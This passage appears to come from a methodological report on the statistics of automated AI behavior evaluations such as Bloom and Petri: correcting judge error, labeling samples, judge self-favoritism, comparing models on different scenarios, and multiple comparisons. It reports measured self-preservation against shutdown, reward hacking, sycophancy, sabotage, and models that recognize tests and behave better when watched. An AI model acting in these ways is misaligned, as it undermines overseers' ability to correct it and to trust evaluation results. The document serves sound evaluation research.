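| Judge's FPR | 35/772 = 0.05 | 112/678 = 0.17 |
| Rate corrected with the error rates from "without memories" | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Memories raised the true rate by 0.11, but the rate measured by the judge rose by 0.20. If the tester labels only the answers without memories and uses the judge's error rates on those answers to correct both groups, the estimated increase becomes slightly less accurate, at 0.22. The same could happen in Bloom if a tester labels one target model's transcripts and uses the results to correct the rates of 15 others.

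A shared correction can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark two models' answers to a multiple-choice test, where the right answers are known. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 0.048. These are the differences that each method estimated, with positive values favoring Gemma:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
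|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.002 | −0.066 |

The shared correction gave wrong results with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The separate corrections gave intervals more than 0.9 wide, which is too wide to be useful. Both problems arose because the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With Mistral Large as judge, TPR − FPR was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies errors in the estimates. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals.

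A small difference is reassuring but doesn't guarantee a good result. In math, the judges' error rates looked similar for both models, and the true difference was only 0.003. Yet the shared correction gave estimates of −0.089 and −0.057, again with intervals that excluded zero.

The labeled transcripts may also differ in kind from those in the suite. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the labeled set contains a larger or smaller share of positives than the suite, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. They won't be if the labeled transcripts are easier to judge. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01 on clear-cut labeled examples, but an FPR of 0.05 on a suite full of borderline conversations. A target model that never shows the behavior would have a measured rate of 0.05 and a corrected rate of (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.045.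 Using labels for one behavior to correct the rate of another carries the same risk, and a new judge, threshold or scoring guide requires new estimates of TPR and FPR.

### Labeling transcripts from the suite itself

The tester can avoid most of these problems by having people label transcripts from the suite whose rate is in question. This may also be more precise. The table compares four ways to use about the same number of labels in the example with 300 rollouts and a measured rate of 0.12:

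| What people label | Number of labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 positives and 100 negatives from another set, used to correct the rate | 150 | 0.028 |
| 150 random rollouts from the suite, without using the judge | 150 | 0.025 |
| The same 150 rollouts, combined with the judge's verdicts on all 300 | 150 | 0.020 |
| All 36 flagged rollouts and a random 100 of the other 264 | 136 | 0.019 |

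Having people read half of the suite gives a more precise result than the correction does. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tried seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though the best came close.

The third method is prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it takes the human rate minus the judge's rate in the labeled sample and adds the result to the judge's rate for the whole suite. If people find the behavior in 10% of the sample and the judge flags 12%, the tester subtracts 2 percentage points from the judge's overall rate. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts agree less with the human labels, so a useless judge adds little error. In Fiedler's biology test, it was the only method to get the direction of the difference right, although it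 overestimated the size (0.149 and 0.137). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labeled set and the test set have different true rates. Their objection is a good reason not to use the method with old labels, but it doesn't apply if the labels are a random sample of the suite.

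For a rare behavior, the last method in the table is probably the most practical. Suppose people confirm 28 of the 36 flagged rollouts and find one missed case in a sample of 100 of the 264 unflagged ones. That suggests about 2.6 missed cases among the 264, so the estimated rate is (28 + 2.6)/300 = 0.102. The estimate depends heavily on how many missed cases the sample contains, since none would give 0.09 and three would give 0.12. The tester can't calculate the TPR directly from these label counts, because people read every flagged transcript but only some of the others.

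Labeling separately for each model is a lot of work. At 136 transcripts per model, a benchmark of 16 models would need 2,176 labeled transcripts for each behavior. A tester who can't label that many could label perhaps 30 from each model to look for large differences in error rates, then report uncorrected rates, with a warning if the error rates differ greatly. In every case, the labelers shouldn't see the judge's scores or the target model's name, and two people should label some of the same transcripts to show how often humans disagree.

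### How reliable recent judges are

Some recent judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior toward users, six people each labeled 30 responses. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and pairs of people who labeled the same responses agreed 88.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 between the judge and humans and 0.76 between humans. *Chain of Risk* (2026) measures agreement at the threshold it uses to call a response unsafe, which is the kind of agreement an elicitation rate requires. On 80 examples, kappa between judges and humans was 0.71 for models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers.

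These results are good, but they may not be good enough for measuring rare behavior. If half of the examples were unsafe, a kappa of 0.74 means about 87% agreement. If the judge also erred equally often on safe and unsafe examples, the TPR would be 0.87 and the FPR 0.13, so a model with a true rate of 0.01 would have a measured rate of 0.14.

Kappa is still more informative than raw agreement. If 5% of rollouts show the behavior, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this problem in practice. Raw agreement between judges was high, but they mostly gave the same common label, such as "safe".

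Judges are too strict in some studies and too lenient in others, so a tester can't assume which way the errors run. The judge in the memory study mostly raised false alarms. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges were too lenient. Of 50 responses, they rated between 14 and 32 percentage points more as appropriate than the stricter clinician did. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 responses that a clinician had rejected and rejected only one that the clinician had accepted. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether AI responses respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and another did the opposite. The most lenient judge, Fanar, missed up to twenty violations for every false alarm, and adding examples to the prompt reduced this ratio to about five to one. One judge refused to score many of the responses that contained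 violations. If a tester excludes these responses from the calculation, the elicitation rate will be too low.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges on 5,003 human-labeled items from essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. The judges included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that outputs only probabilities. On scales with several ordered levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The three language models also repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among such judges would keep most of these errors. The tasks did not test for misaligned behavior, but the results show that judges from different developers can agree and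 still be wrong.

### Judges scoring their own family

Claude Opus 4.1 judged every model in Bloom's benchmark, including itself and other Claude models, and the Claude models had the lowest rates overall. The 40 hand-scored transcripts can't rule out favoritism toward Claude models, because the published correlations combine transcripts from different target models. However, Opus 4.1 did score many of its own transcripts high for self-preservation, which gave it a rate of 0.85.

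Several studies have found that judges favor their own answers. A model that prefers its own answers may just write better ones, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how other judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so removing model names from Bloom transcripts probably wouldn't help much.

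The evidence that judges favor related models is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that also handle images, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would be positive 7% of the time. Fiedler's biology test found the opposite effect, with Gemma 4 rating the related Gemma 3 below Qwen although Gemma 3 was more accurate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that judges favor their own family even when they score against a rubric, which is closer to what Bloom's judge does.

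These studies all concern the quality of answers, and a judge that favors its own style might still detect its own sycophancy. The tester should therefore check for the bias directly by having a judge from another developer score the same transcripts. For example, if the Claude judge gives a rate of 0.10 for Claude models and 0.40 for the others, and the outside judge gives 0.16 and 0.42, the Claude judge's rate is lower by 0.06 for Claude models and by 0.02 for the others. The difference of 0.04 is a possible bias. The outside judge could be the biased one, so people should read the transcripts that the two judges scored differently.

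### Checking the whole pipeline

Even a good judge can't detect a behavior that the evaluator never elicits. The earlier experiment with ten deliberate quirks tested the evaluator and judge together. Gupta and colleagues hid the quirk instructions from both, so neither could identify the instructed model by reading its system prompt.

The rates separated the instructed models from the uninstructed ones for nine quirks, by widely varying margins. According to Anthropic, the instructed models had rates near 100% for flattery and for becoming increasingly peppy, but only about 43–45% for deferring to users. A rate of 45% could mean that the model often ignored its instructions, that the evaluator created too few opportunities for the behavior, or that the judge missed cases. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it can't be used to estimate the judge's TPR. The uninstructed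 models' near-zero rates do show that the judge rarely raised false alarms for those behaviors.

Separating two versions is also a fairly easy test for a judge to pass. With a poor judge that has a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.20, versions with true rates of 0 and 0.90 would have measured rates of 0.20 and 0.47. Both measured rates are badly wrong, but 150 rollouts per version would easily tell them apart.

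The tenth quirk was self-promotion. When the seed configuration included example transcripts, the rate was about 65% for the uninstructed model and about 57% for the instructed one. With 150 rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 percentage points, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance. The transcripts showed that the self-promotion was real, which ruled out an explanation the rates alone could not, that the judge had confused ordinary confidence with self-promotion. The pipeline had therefore measured the quirk reasonably well, and the mistake was to assume that a model without the instructions wouldn't show it.

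## Comparing models tested on different scenarios

Even with an accurate judge, two models' elicitation rates may not be comparable, because Bloom by default writes different scenarios for each target model and its evaluator then responds to each model differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates, and both apply here. The rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. In their medical example of the first condition, comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one can't show which treatment works better, however many patients take part.

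### What has to match

For elicitation rates, the two conditions look like this:

| | What the two rates have to share | What can make either rate invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The definition and the strength that counts | A definition that includes harmless conduct |
| Scenarios | The population of situations | Scenarios that leave no room for the behavior |
| Conditions | Evaluator, turn limit, tools, reasoning effort, number of tries | Evaluator refusals and early stops |
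| Judge | – | Errors, especially if they differ between target models |

The judge has a dash because the estimand assumes a judge that makes no errors.

Giving every model the same test doesn't guarantee validity. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that a published study had classed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answered all ten would get a rate of 1.00, even though only one of its answers would be a clear violation.

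The same setting also doesn't always create the same conditions across models. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preferential bias at higher reasoning effort, with the largest drop between medium and high. "Medium" may mean a very different amount of reasoning in another developer's model.

Two models can also get different rates on identical prompts for reasons unrelated to the behavior the tester wants to measure. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) tested whether models' values bias their factual answers. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have and adds that an estimate on one side of a threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause. GPT models showed less bias than Claude models, but the paper notes that the GPT models may have weaker preferences about the outcome, so they aren't necessarily better at keeping their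 values out of their answers.

### New scenarios from the same configuration

If the ideation model writes a separate suite for each target model from the same seed configuration, all the suites sample the same population of scenarios. One model may get a more provocative suite by chance, which adds noise to the comparison but doesn't bias it.

That noise can still be considerable. With rates near 0.5 and three suites of 100 rollouts per model, the standard error of the difference is 0.041 if all rollouts are independent. If the underlying rate also varies between suites with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, the standard error rises to 0.058.

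Self-preferential bias is an exception. Bloom's tests for it reveal the target model's identity to the models in every stage, because the scenario has to present one option as the target's own work. The ideation model could therefore write different kinds of scenarios for Claude than for Gemini, and running more suites wouldn't remove that difference.

### Different configurations and evaluators

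Rates from different configurations estimate different quantities, and a seemingly minor setting can be enough to change the mix of scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write 100 single-turn questions to test for political bias, and another model classified the questions by topic and political slant. They then changed one setting at a time and repeated each version three times:

- With GPT-5 as the ideation model, nearly all questions were neutral.
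- Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models, and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant.
- When Opus 4.1 could search the web and had links to both parties' platforms, its questions were mostly neutral and about policy.
- Two politically charged examples in the configuration made the questions more charged on both sides.

The effect of reasoning effort is unclear, because the report's main text calls it not meaningful while the appendix describes an almost perfect political balance with reasoning switched off. The experiment also covers only the questions, not target models' answers. But if charged questions elicit more bias than neutral ones, a model tested on GPT-5's questions would get a lower elicitation rate than the same model tested on Grok 4's.

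Changing the evaluator can change the result even when the scenarios stay the same. In the experiment described earlier, Gupta and colleagues used 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, and GPT-5 as evaluator barely separated the peppy model from its ordinary counterpart. Opus 4.1 produced the largest separation overall, but it had also written the scenarios and judged the transcripts, which may have helped it. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating technical environments, so the best evaluator probably depends on the behavior.

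Newer models show the same sensitivity. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test two target models with two evaluators on coding tasks. Each score in the table is an average over 20 rollouts, on a scale from 1 to 10. Reward hacking here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks.

| Behavior and target model | GPT-5.6 Sol as evaluator | Grok 4.5 as evaluator |
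|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking, Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy, Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

When either the Grok evaluator or the GPT evaluator tests both DeepSeek and Grok, the scores don't support the conclusion that DeepSeek reward hacks more than Grok. But if one laboratory tested DeepSeek with the Grok evaluator and another tested Grok with the GPT evaluator, DeepSeek would score 3.85 for reward hacking and Grok would score 1.70, which would suggest that DeepSeek does it more.

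The information the evaluator receives also affects the scores. When Slater and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a real codebase for inspiration, DeepSeek's average for sycophancy fell to 4.10 and Grok's rose to 5.00, which reversed their order. The new order could be chance, because each average has a margin of error of about 1 point. The change in the gap, from 2.35 to −0.90, is more than three times its standard error, so it probably isn't chance, although it is the most striking of several such changes. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several evaluators in a pilot.

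Some tests are much less sensitive. In *TurnFlow*, where fixed rules decide what the simulated user does next, four target models ranked in the same order with each of three models playing the user. Results in *Claw-Eval* were less stable when both the simulated user and the judge were replaced. With GPT-5.4 in these roles instead of Claude Opus 4.6, the share of dialogues that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in all three runs fell from 65.8% to 34.2%. GPT-5.4's own share fell only from 60.5% to 47.4%, which put it ahead of Gemini. Opus 4.6 ranked first in all three settings, but its lead in two of them was 2.6 points, which would be a single dialogue in a set of 38, the size that fits the percentages. Because both roles changed together, the effect of the simulated user can't be separated from that of the judge.

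Model rankings may stay the same when a change in settings shifts every model's rate, but the evidence from Bloom is mixed. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias under different settings and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W was 0.66 across different numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths and 0.38 across four levels of evaluator reasoning effort. The last value is compatible with random order (p = 0.21). Anthropic describes the rankings as largely consistent and reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias at every setting. That can't be quite right for reasoning effort, because if one of the four models showed the least bias at all four levels, W would be at least 0.60.

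### Evaluators that adapt to the target model

The same evaluator can give different target models different tests. Suppose two models each have a 0.2 chance of showing the behavior whenever the evaluator pushes for it. One refuses flatly, and the evaluator stops after one attempt. The other deflects politely, and the evaluator tries three times. Their expected rates are 0.20 and 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

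*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulated user with the same model, prompts and settings for every target, but the user adapts its messages to the target's replies for up to six turns. Its instructions encourage it to persist and to change tactics when the target deflects, so a target that deflects will face more tactics than one that gives in immediately. To choose the model for this role, five experts rated how realistic six candidates were. Realism is a sensible criterion, but it doesn't ensure that the user pushes every target equally hard.

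The comparison is fair if the tester wants to know how often this particular evaluator, free to adapt, elicits the behavior from each model. It may even be better than comparing how the models respond to the same words, since real users also adapt, but the report should state which comparison it makes. Slater and colleagues treat a rollout as the joint product of evaluator and target, so they analyze each pairing separately. A tester with only one evaluator can at least report the average number of turns and attempts for each target model.

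### Shared, verbatim and weighted scenarios

The most practical remedy is to test every target model on the same scenarios. Meridian Labs provides a Petri Bloom example that runs six target models on the same saved folder of scenarios. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used Petri Bloom to compare versions of a small model on self-preservation. GPT-5.4-mini produced 36 valid scenarios of the 40 requested, and every version was tested on those 36. The study estimated noise by testing one version three times on the same set, so the estimate leaves out the variation that new scenarios would add.

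Using the same scenarios for every model also makes it worthwhile to spend more effort on each scenario. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combined scenarios from Bloom, Petri and human authors, had people review all the machine-written ones, and ran the collection on 24 models from nine providers. Reviewing a separate set of scenarios for each model would have taken far more work.

A shared set can still put one model at a disadvantage if the set's developers chose scenarios that made that model fail. Betley and colleagues mainly tried out their tasks on Claude Opus models, so they expect their results to make those models look worse relative to others. In Bloom, the example transcripts could cause the same problem. For the ranking of Claude models by self-preferential bias, all the examples came from Sonnet 4, although Gupta and colleagues report that the method also worked on the other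 models. Testers can reduce the problem by taking examples from several models, or by fixing the scenarios before running any target model on them.

Fixed scenarios can also leak into training data, as Anthropic warns, so a newer model may do well because it was trained on them. The tester can instead generate a new set of scenarios for each comparison and run every model on it, including the old ones. Rerunning the old models takes extra rollouts and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws them.

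To compare models' responses to identical words, Bloom can write exact system prompts and user messages for the evaluator to use verbatim. This only works for single-turn tests, so it suits self-preferential bias but not long-horizon sabotage. Longer conversations could in principle use pre-written messages, but the user's second message couldn't respond to what the target model had just written. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes the conversations in benchmarks with pre-written user messages as unnatural and shallow.

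If the suites already exist and contain different scenarios, the tester can classify the scenarios and weight the types equally. Suppose that models E and F have the following results in a test for political bias:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Charged questions | 28/70 = 0.40 | 18/40 = 0.45 |
| Neutral questions | 3/30 = 0.10 | 9/60 = 0.15 |
| Unweighted rate | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Rate with both types weighted equally | 0.25 | 0.30 |

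Model E has the higher overall rate only because it got more charged questions; Model F has the higher rate on both types. The weighted difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.06, so these suites are too small to show which model is more biased. Weighting also can't correct for differences within a type, such as one model getting more provocative charged questions, or for a type missing from one suite.

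### The standard error of a difference

For models tested on separate scenarios, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two rates. In Bloom's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 had a rate of 0.85 for self-preservation and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.82, each from 300 rollouts. The standard errors are 0.021 and 0.022, so the standard error of the difference is 0.030. The 95% interval is 0.03 ± 0.06, or −0.03 to 0.09. The benchmark therefore doesn't show which of the two resists shutdown more often. If the suites varied more than chance predicts, the interval would be wider still.

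Checking whether the two models' own intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test for a difference between their rates. For example, rates of 0.85 and 0.78 from 300 rollouts each have simple intervals of 0.81 to 0.89 and 0.73 to 0.83. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.01 to 0.13, which excludes zero.

For rates near 0 or 1, the tester can combine the Wilson intervals of the two rates with a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe. If p_A is the higher rate, L_A is its lower limit and U_B is the upper limit of the other rate, the lower limit of the difference is

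p_A − p_B − √((p_A − L_A)² + (U_B − p_B)²)

The upper limit adds √((U_A − p_A)² + (p_B − L_B)²) to the difference instead. On delusional sycophancy, Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of 0.02 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.00. If these rates come from six and zero positives in 300 each, the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.043. If they come from five and one, which round to the same rates, the interval includes zero. Readers therefore can't tell from the rounded rates whether the models differ.

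When both models face the same scenarios, some of the noise cancels out, because a provocative scenario tends to raise both rates. The formula then has an additional term:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

Suppose two models are each tested on 100 scenarios and both have rates near 0.5, so each rate has a standard error of 0.05. If the models are tested on different scenarios, the standard error of the difference between their rates is 0.071. If they are tested on the same scenarios and their yes/no results have a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, it is √(0.0025 + 0.0025 − 0.0025) = 0.050. Getting the same precision from separate scenarios would take 200 for each model.

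For yes/no results, there is an easier way to compute it. Let b be the number of scenarios in which only the first model shows the behavior, and c the number in which only the second does. The difference in rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Suppose that two models have these results on 100 shared scenarios:

| | Second model shows the behavior | Second model doesn't |
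|---|---|---|
| First model shows the behavior | 40 | 15 |
| First model doesn't | 5 | 40 |

The rates are 0.55 and 0.45, and the paired standard error is √(20 − 1)/100 = 0.044. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.01 to 0.19. Ignoring the pairing would give an interval of −0.04 to 0.24 from the same transcripts, suggesting that the models might not differ. As a check, McNemar's test treats the 20 scenarios on which the models disagree as fair coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as extreme as 15 to 5, in either direction, is 4%.

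Miller and Wang both recommend paired comparisons wherever possible, and Miller suggests publishing the correlation with each difference. Chance variation within scenarios limits the benefit. In the earlier half-and-half mixture, two models with the same θ in every scenario would have a correlation of only 0.64. An adaptive evaluator may lower the correlation further by turning one scenario into two different conversations. The formula still holds, because it uses the observed correlation.

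Before running the study, the tester should calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect. A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the study to have an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level. With 300 rollouts per model and rates near 0.5, that is a difference of 0.11 if the models are tested on separate scenarios, or 0.08 if they are tested on the same scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

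Variants of one scenario form a cluster in a paired comparison too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's behavior at different times, therefore resamples each question together with its paraphrases. It also runs a null test that compares two samples from the same model. A Bloom user can do this by testing one target model twice and analyzing the results as if they came from two models. If the 95% intervals from many such comparisons exclude zero much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small.

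To claim that two models behave alike, the tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter (the "equivalence bound" in the same study) and then check that the whole interval falls within that bound. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. For Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, the interval of −0.03 to 0.09 falls within a bound of 0.10 but not within one of 0.05. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to more than two models at once on one set of scenarios.

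### Models that recognize a test

Models given identical scenarios are still tested under different conditions if only some of them recognize the scenarios as tests. In Bloom's benchmark, only Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly showed signs of recognizing this, typically by writing in their reasoning that the interaction was probably an evaluation. The three Claude models also had elicitation rates at or near 0.00 for sycophancy and sabotage.

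A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and its elicitation rate would then understate how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that it expressed less awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then took more misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. This supports the concern for Sonnet 4.5, but awareness alone can't explain Bloom's low rates, because Grok 4 also repeatedly showed awareness and its rates ranged from 0.43 to 0.70.

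A model's awareness that it is being tested might even raise its elicitation rate. When Slater and colleagues gave the Grok evaluator a real codebase, the judges rated the reward-hacking scenarios as more realistic, and Grok 4.5's average for reward hacking fell from 4.78 to 1.32. They suggest that models may regard workarounds as more acceptable in an obvious toy problem, or that the codebase may have restricted the evaluator to less effective scenarios. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the judges rarely detected explicit awareness in any condition.

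A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes test questions from real users' messages. Each model then answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times. A judge found at least weak signs that the model knew it was being tested in 6.1% of the answers from Olmo3-32B but only 0.17% of those from Nemotron3-49B. The internal pattern barely predicted which questions would produce these signs, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model. However, the pattern may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and ordinary chat.

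Rates of expressed awareness also differ among recent models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Kimi K2.6 and Inkling were among those that exceeded 5%. The study excluded transcripts with expressed awareness from most of its analyses, which it acknowledges may have introduced selection effects.

Such a filter removes different scenarios for each target model, so the models no longer share a set. Suppose that model J recognizes 120 of 300 shared scenarios as tests and model K recognizes none:

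| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| The 120 scenarios that J recognizes | 6 (0.05) | 14 (0.12) |
| The other 180 scenarios | 54 (0.30) | 58 (0.32) |
| All 300 scenarios | 60 (0.20) | 72 (0.24) |

After filtering, J has a rate of 0.30 and K still has 0.24, so J appears worse. But K also has a higher rate on the 180 scenarios that J didn't recognize, which brought out the behavior more in both models. The filter reversed the order because it removed the less provocative scenarios for J only.

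The tester can avoid this by comparing the models only on scenarios that neither of them recognized as tests. That works for two models, but with many models too few scenarios remain. If each of 16 models independently recognizes 10% of the scenarios, only 0.9^16 = 19% of the set is left. The remaining scenarios are also unrepresentative, since they are probably the most realistic ones, and they still include some that a model recognized without saying so. It's better to keep the full shared set for the main comparison and report each model's rate of expressed awareness next to its elicitation rate. The tester can also rerun the set with a sentence in the system prompt saying that the interaction is a test. If one model's rate falls sharply and another's doesn't, the first model's original rate depends more on whether it recognized the scenarios.

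## Ranking many models at once

Sixteen models form 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. If they all had the same true rate for a behavior and a tester compared every pair at the 5% level, about six pairs would appear to differ. Over Bloom's four behaviors, about 24 of 480 comparisons would be false alarms. Someone who scans a chart for the largest gaps informally makes all these comparisons, so a gap found that way needs stronger evidence than one the tester planned to check beforehand.

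The highest and lowest rates in a long list are the most misleading. If 16 models all have a true rate of 0.50 and 300 independent rollouts each, each measured rate has a standard error of 0.029, and on average the highest is 0.55 and the lowest 0.45. That gap is 2.5 times the standard error of a difference, so it looks significant unless the comparison accounts for picking the extremes of 16.

Even when the models really differ, the highest and lowest measured rates are still exaggerated. If the true rates vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, only 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.029²) = 75% of the variance in the measured rates comes from real differences between models. The best guess for a model measured at 0.60 is therefore 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.575, and a second test on new scenarios would probably give a lower rate.

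In Bloom's benchmark, some rates are near 0 and others near 0.9, so this hardly affects the list as a whole. It matters more among similar models. Most GPT models had rates between 0.53 and 0.61 for self-preferential bias. With 300 rollouts each, a difference of 0.08 between two models has a p-value just below 0.05 if the tester chose them in advance. But here 0.08 is the gap between the highest and lowest rates in a group, and even among three identical models, those would differ by at least 0.08 about 12% of the time.

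### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 pairs, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. This keeps the chance of one or more false differences in the list to 5% or less.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many real differences. The tester sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses this method partly because it works however the tests depend on one another. Comparisons between models are dependent because they share models: each of 16 models appears in 15 pairs.

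False discovery control is more permissive. It allows some of the declared differences to be false but limits their expected share to, say, 5%. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the limit for the k-th smallest of K p-values is 0.05 × k/K. The tester finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that difference real, along with all those with smaller p-values.

Four models make six pairs. With these invented p-values, the three methods give different results:

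| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Differences found | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without any correction, the tester would have declared five differences.

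Holm's correction suits published claims that one model shows a behavior less often than another, because a single wrong claim can do harm. False discovery control suits screening, such as choosing which pairs deserve more rollouts, where a few wasted follow-ups do little harm. The guarantee of false discovery control assumes a limited kind of dependence between the tests, and comparisons that share a model don't strictly satisfy that assumption.

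A single comparison chosen in advance needs neither method. A developer who only wants to compare a new model with 15 older ones needs to correct for 15 comparisons, provided they chose them before seeing the rates.

### The smallest detectable differences

Correcting for many comparisons makes real differences harder to find. The table gives the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time, for rates near 0.5 and independent rollouts on separate scenarios:

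| Rollouts per model | One planned comparison | All 120 pairs, Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The first column of differences uses the 2.8 standard errors from the previous section, which is 1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for 80% power. For 120 pairs, 3.53 replaces 1.96. Holm's correction can detect slightly smaller differences than those in the last column when many of the models really differ.

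A benchmark of Bloom's size can therefore separate a model at 0.70 from one at 0.50, but it will often miss a difference of 0.10. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in any of the 120 pairs would take about 3,800 rollouts per model. If the developer with one new model corrects for 15 comparisons, the detectable difference with 300 rollouts falls from 0.18 to 0.15. Running all models on the same scenarios helps more, lowering it from 0.18 to 0.13 if the results for each pair have a correlation of 0.5. For rates near 0.1, all these detectable differences are about 40% smaller. If whole suites shift as in the earlier example, the detectable difference with three suites of 100 rises to 0.16 for one planned comparison and 0.25 for all pairs.

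### Why overlapping bars are a poor test

Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict for one planned comparison, as the previous section showed, but too lenient for 120. Two intervals of equal width don't overlap when the difference between the measured rates exceeds 2.77 times its standard error. This happens 0.6% of the time for two models with the same true rate, so 120 such pairs would produce about 0.7 false differences on average.

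Bloom's own bars show one standard deviation across three suites. If suite rates follow a normal distribution, the bars of two identical models fail to overlap about 8% of the time, so ten of the 120 pairs would appear to differ. That is about 15 times as many false differences as a reader would get by applying the same visual rule to the other kind of chart.

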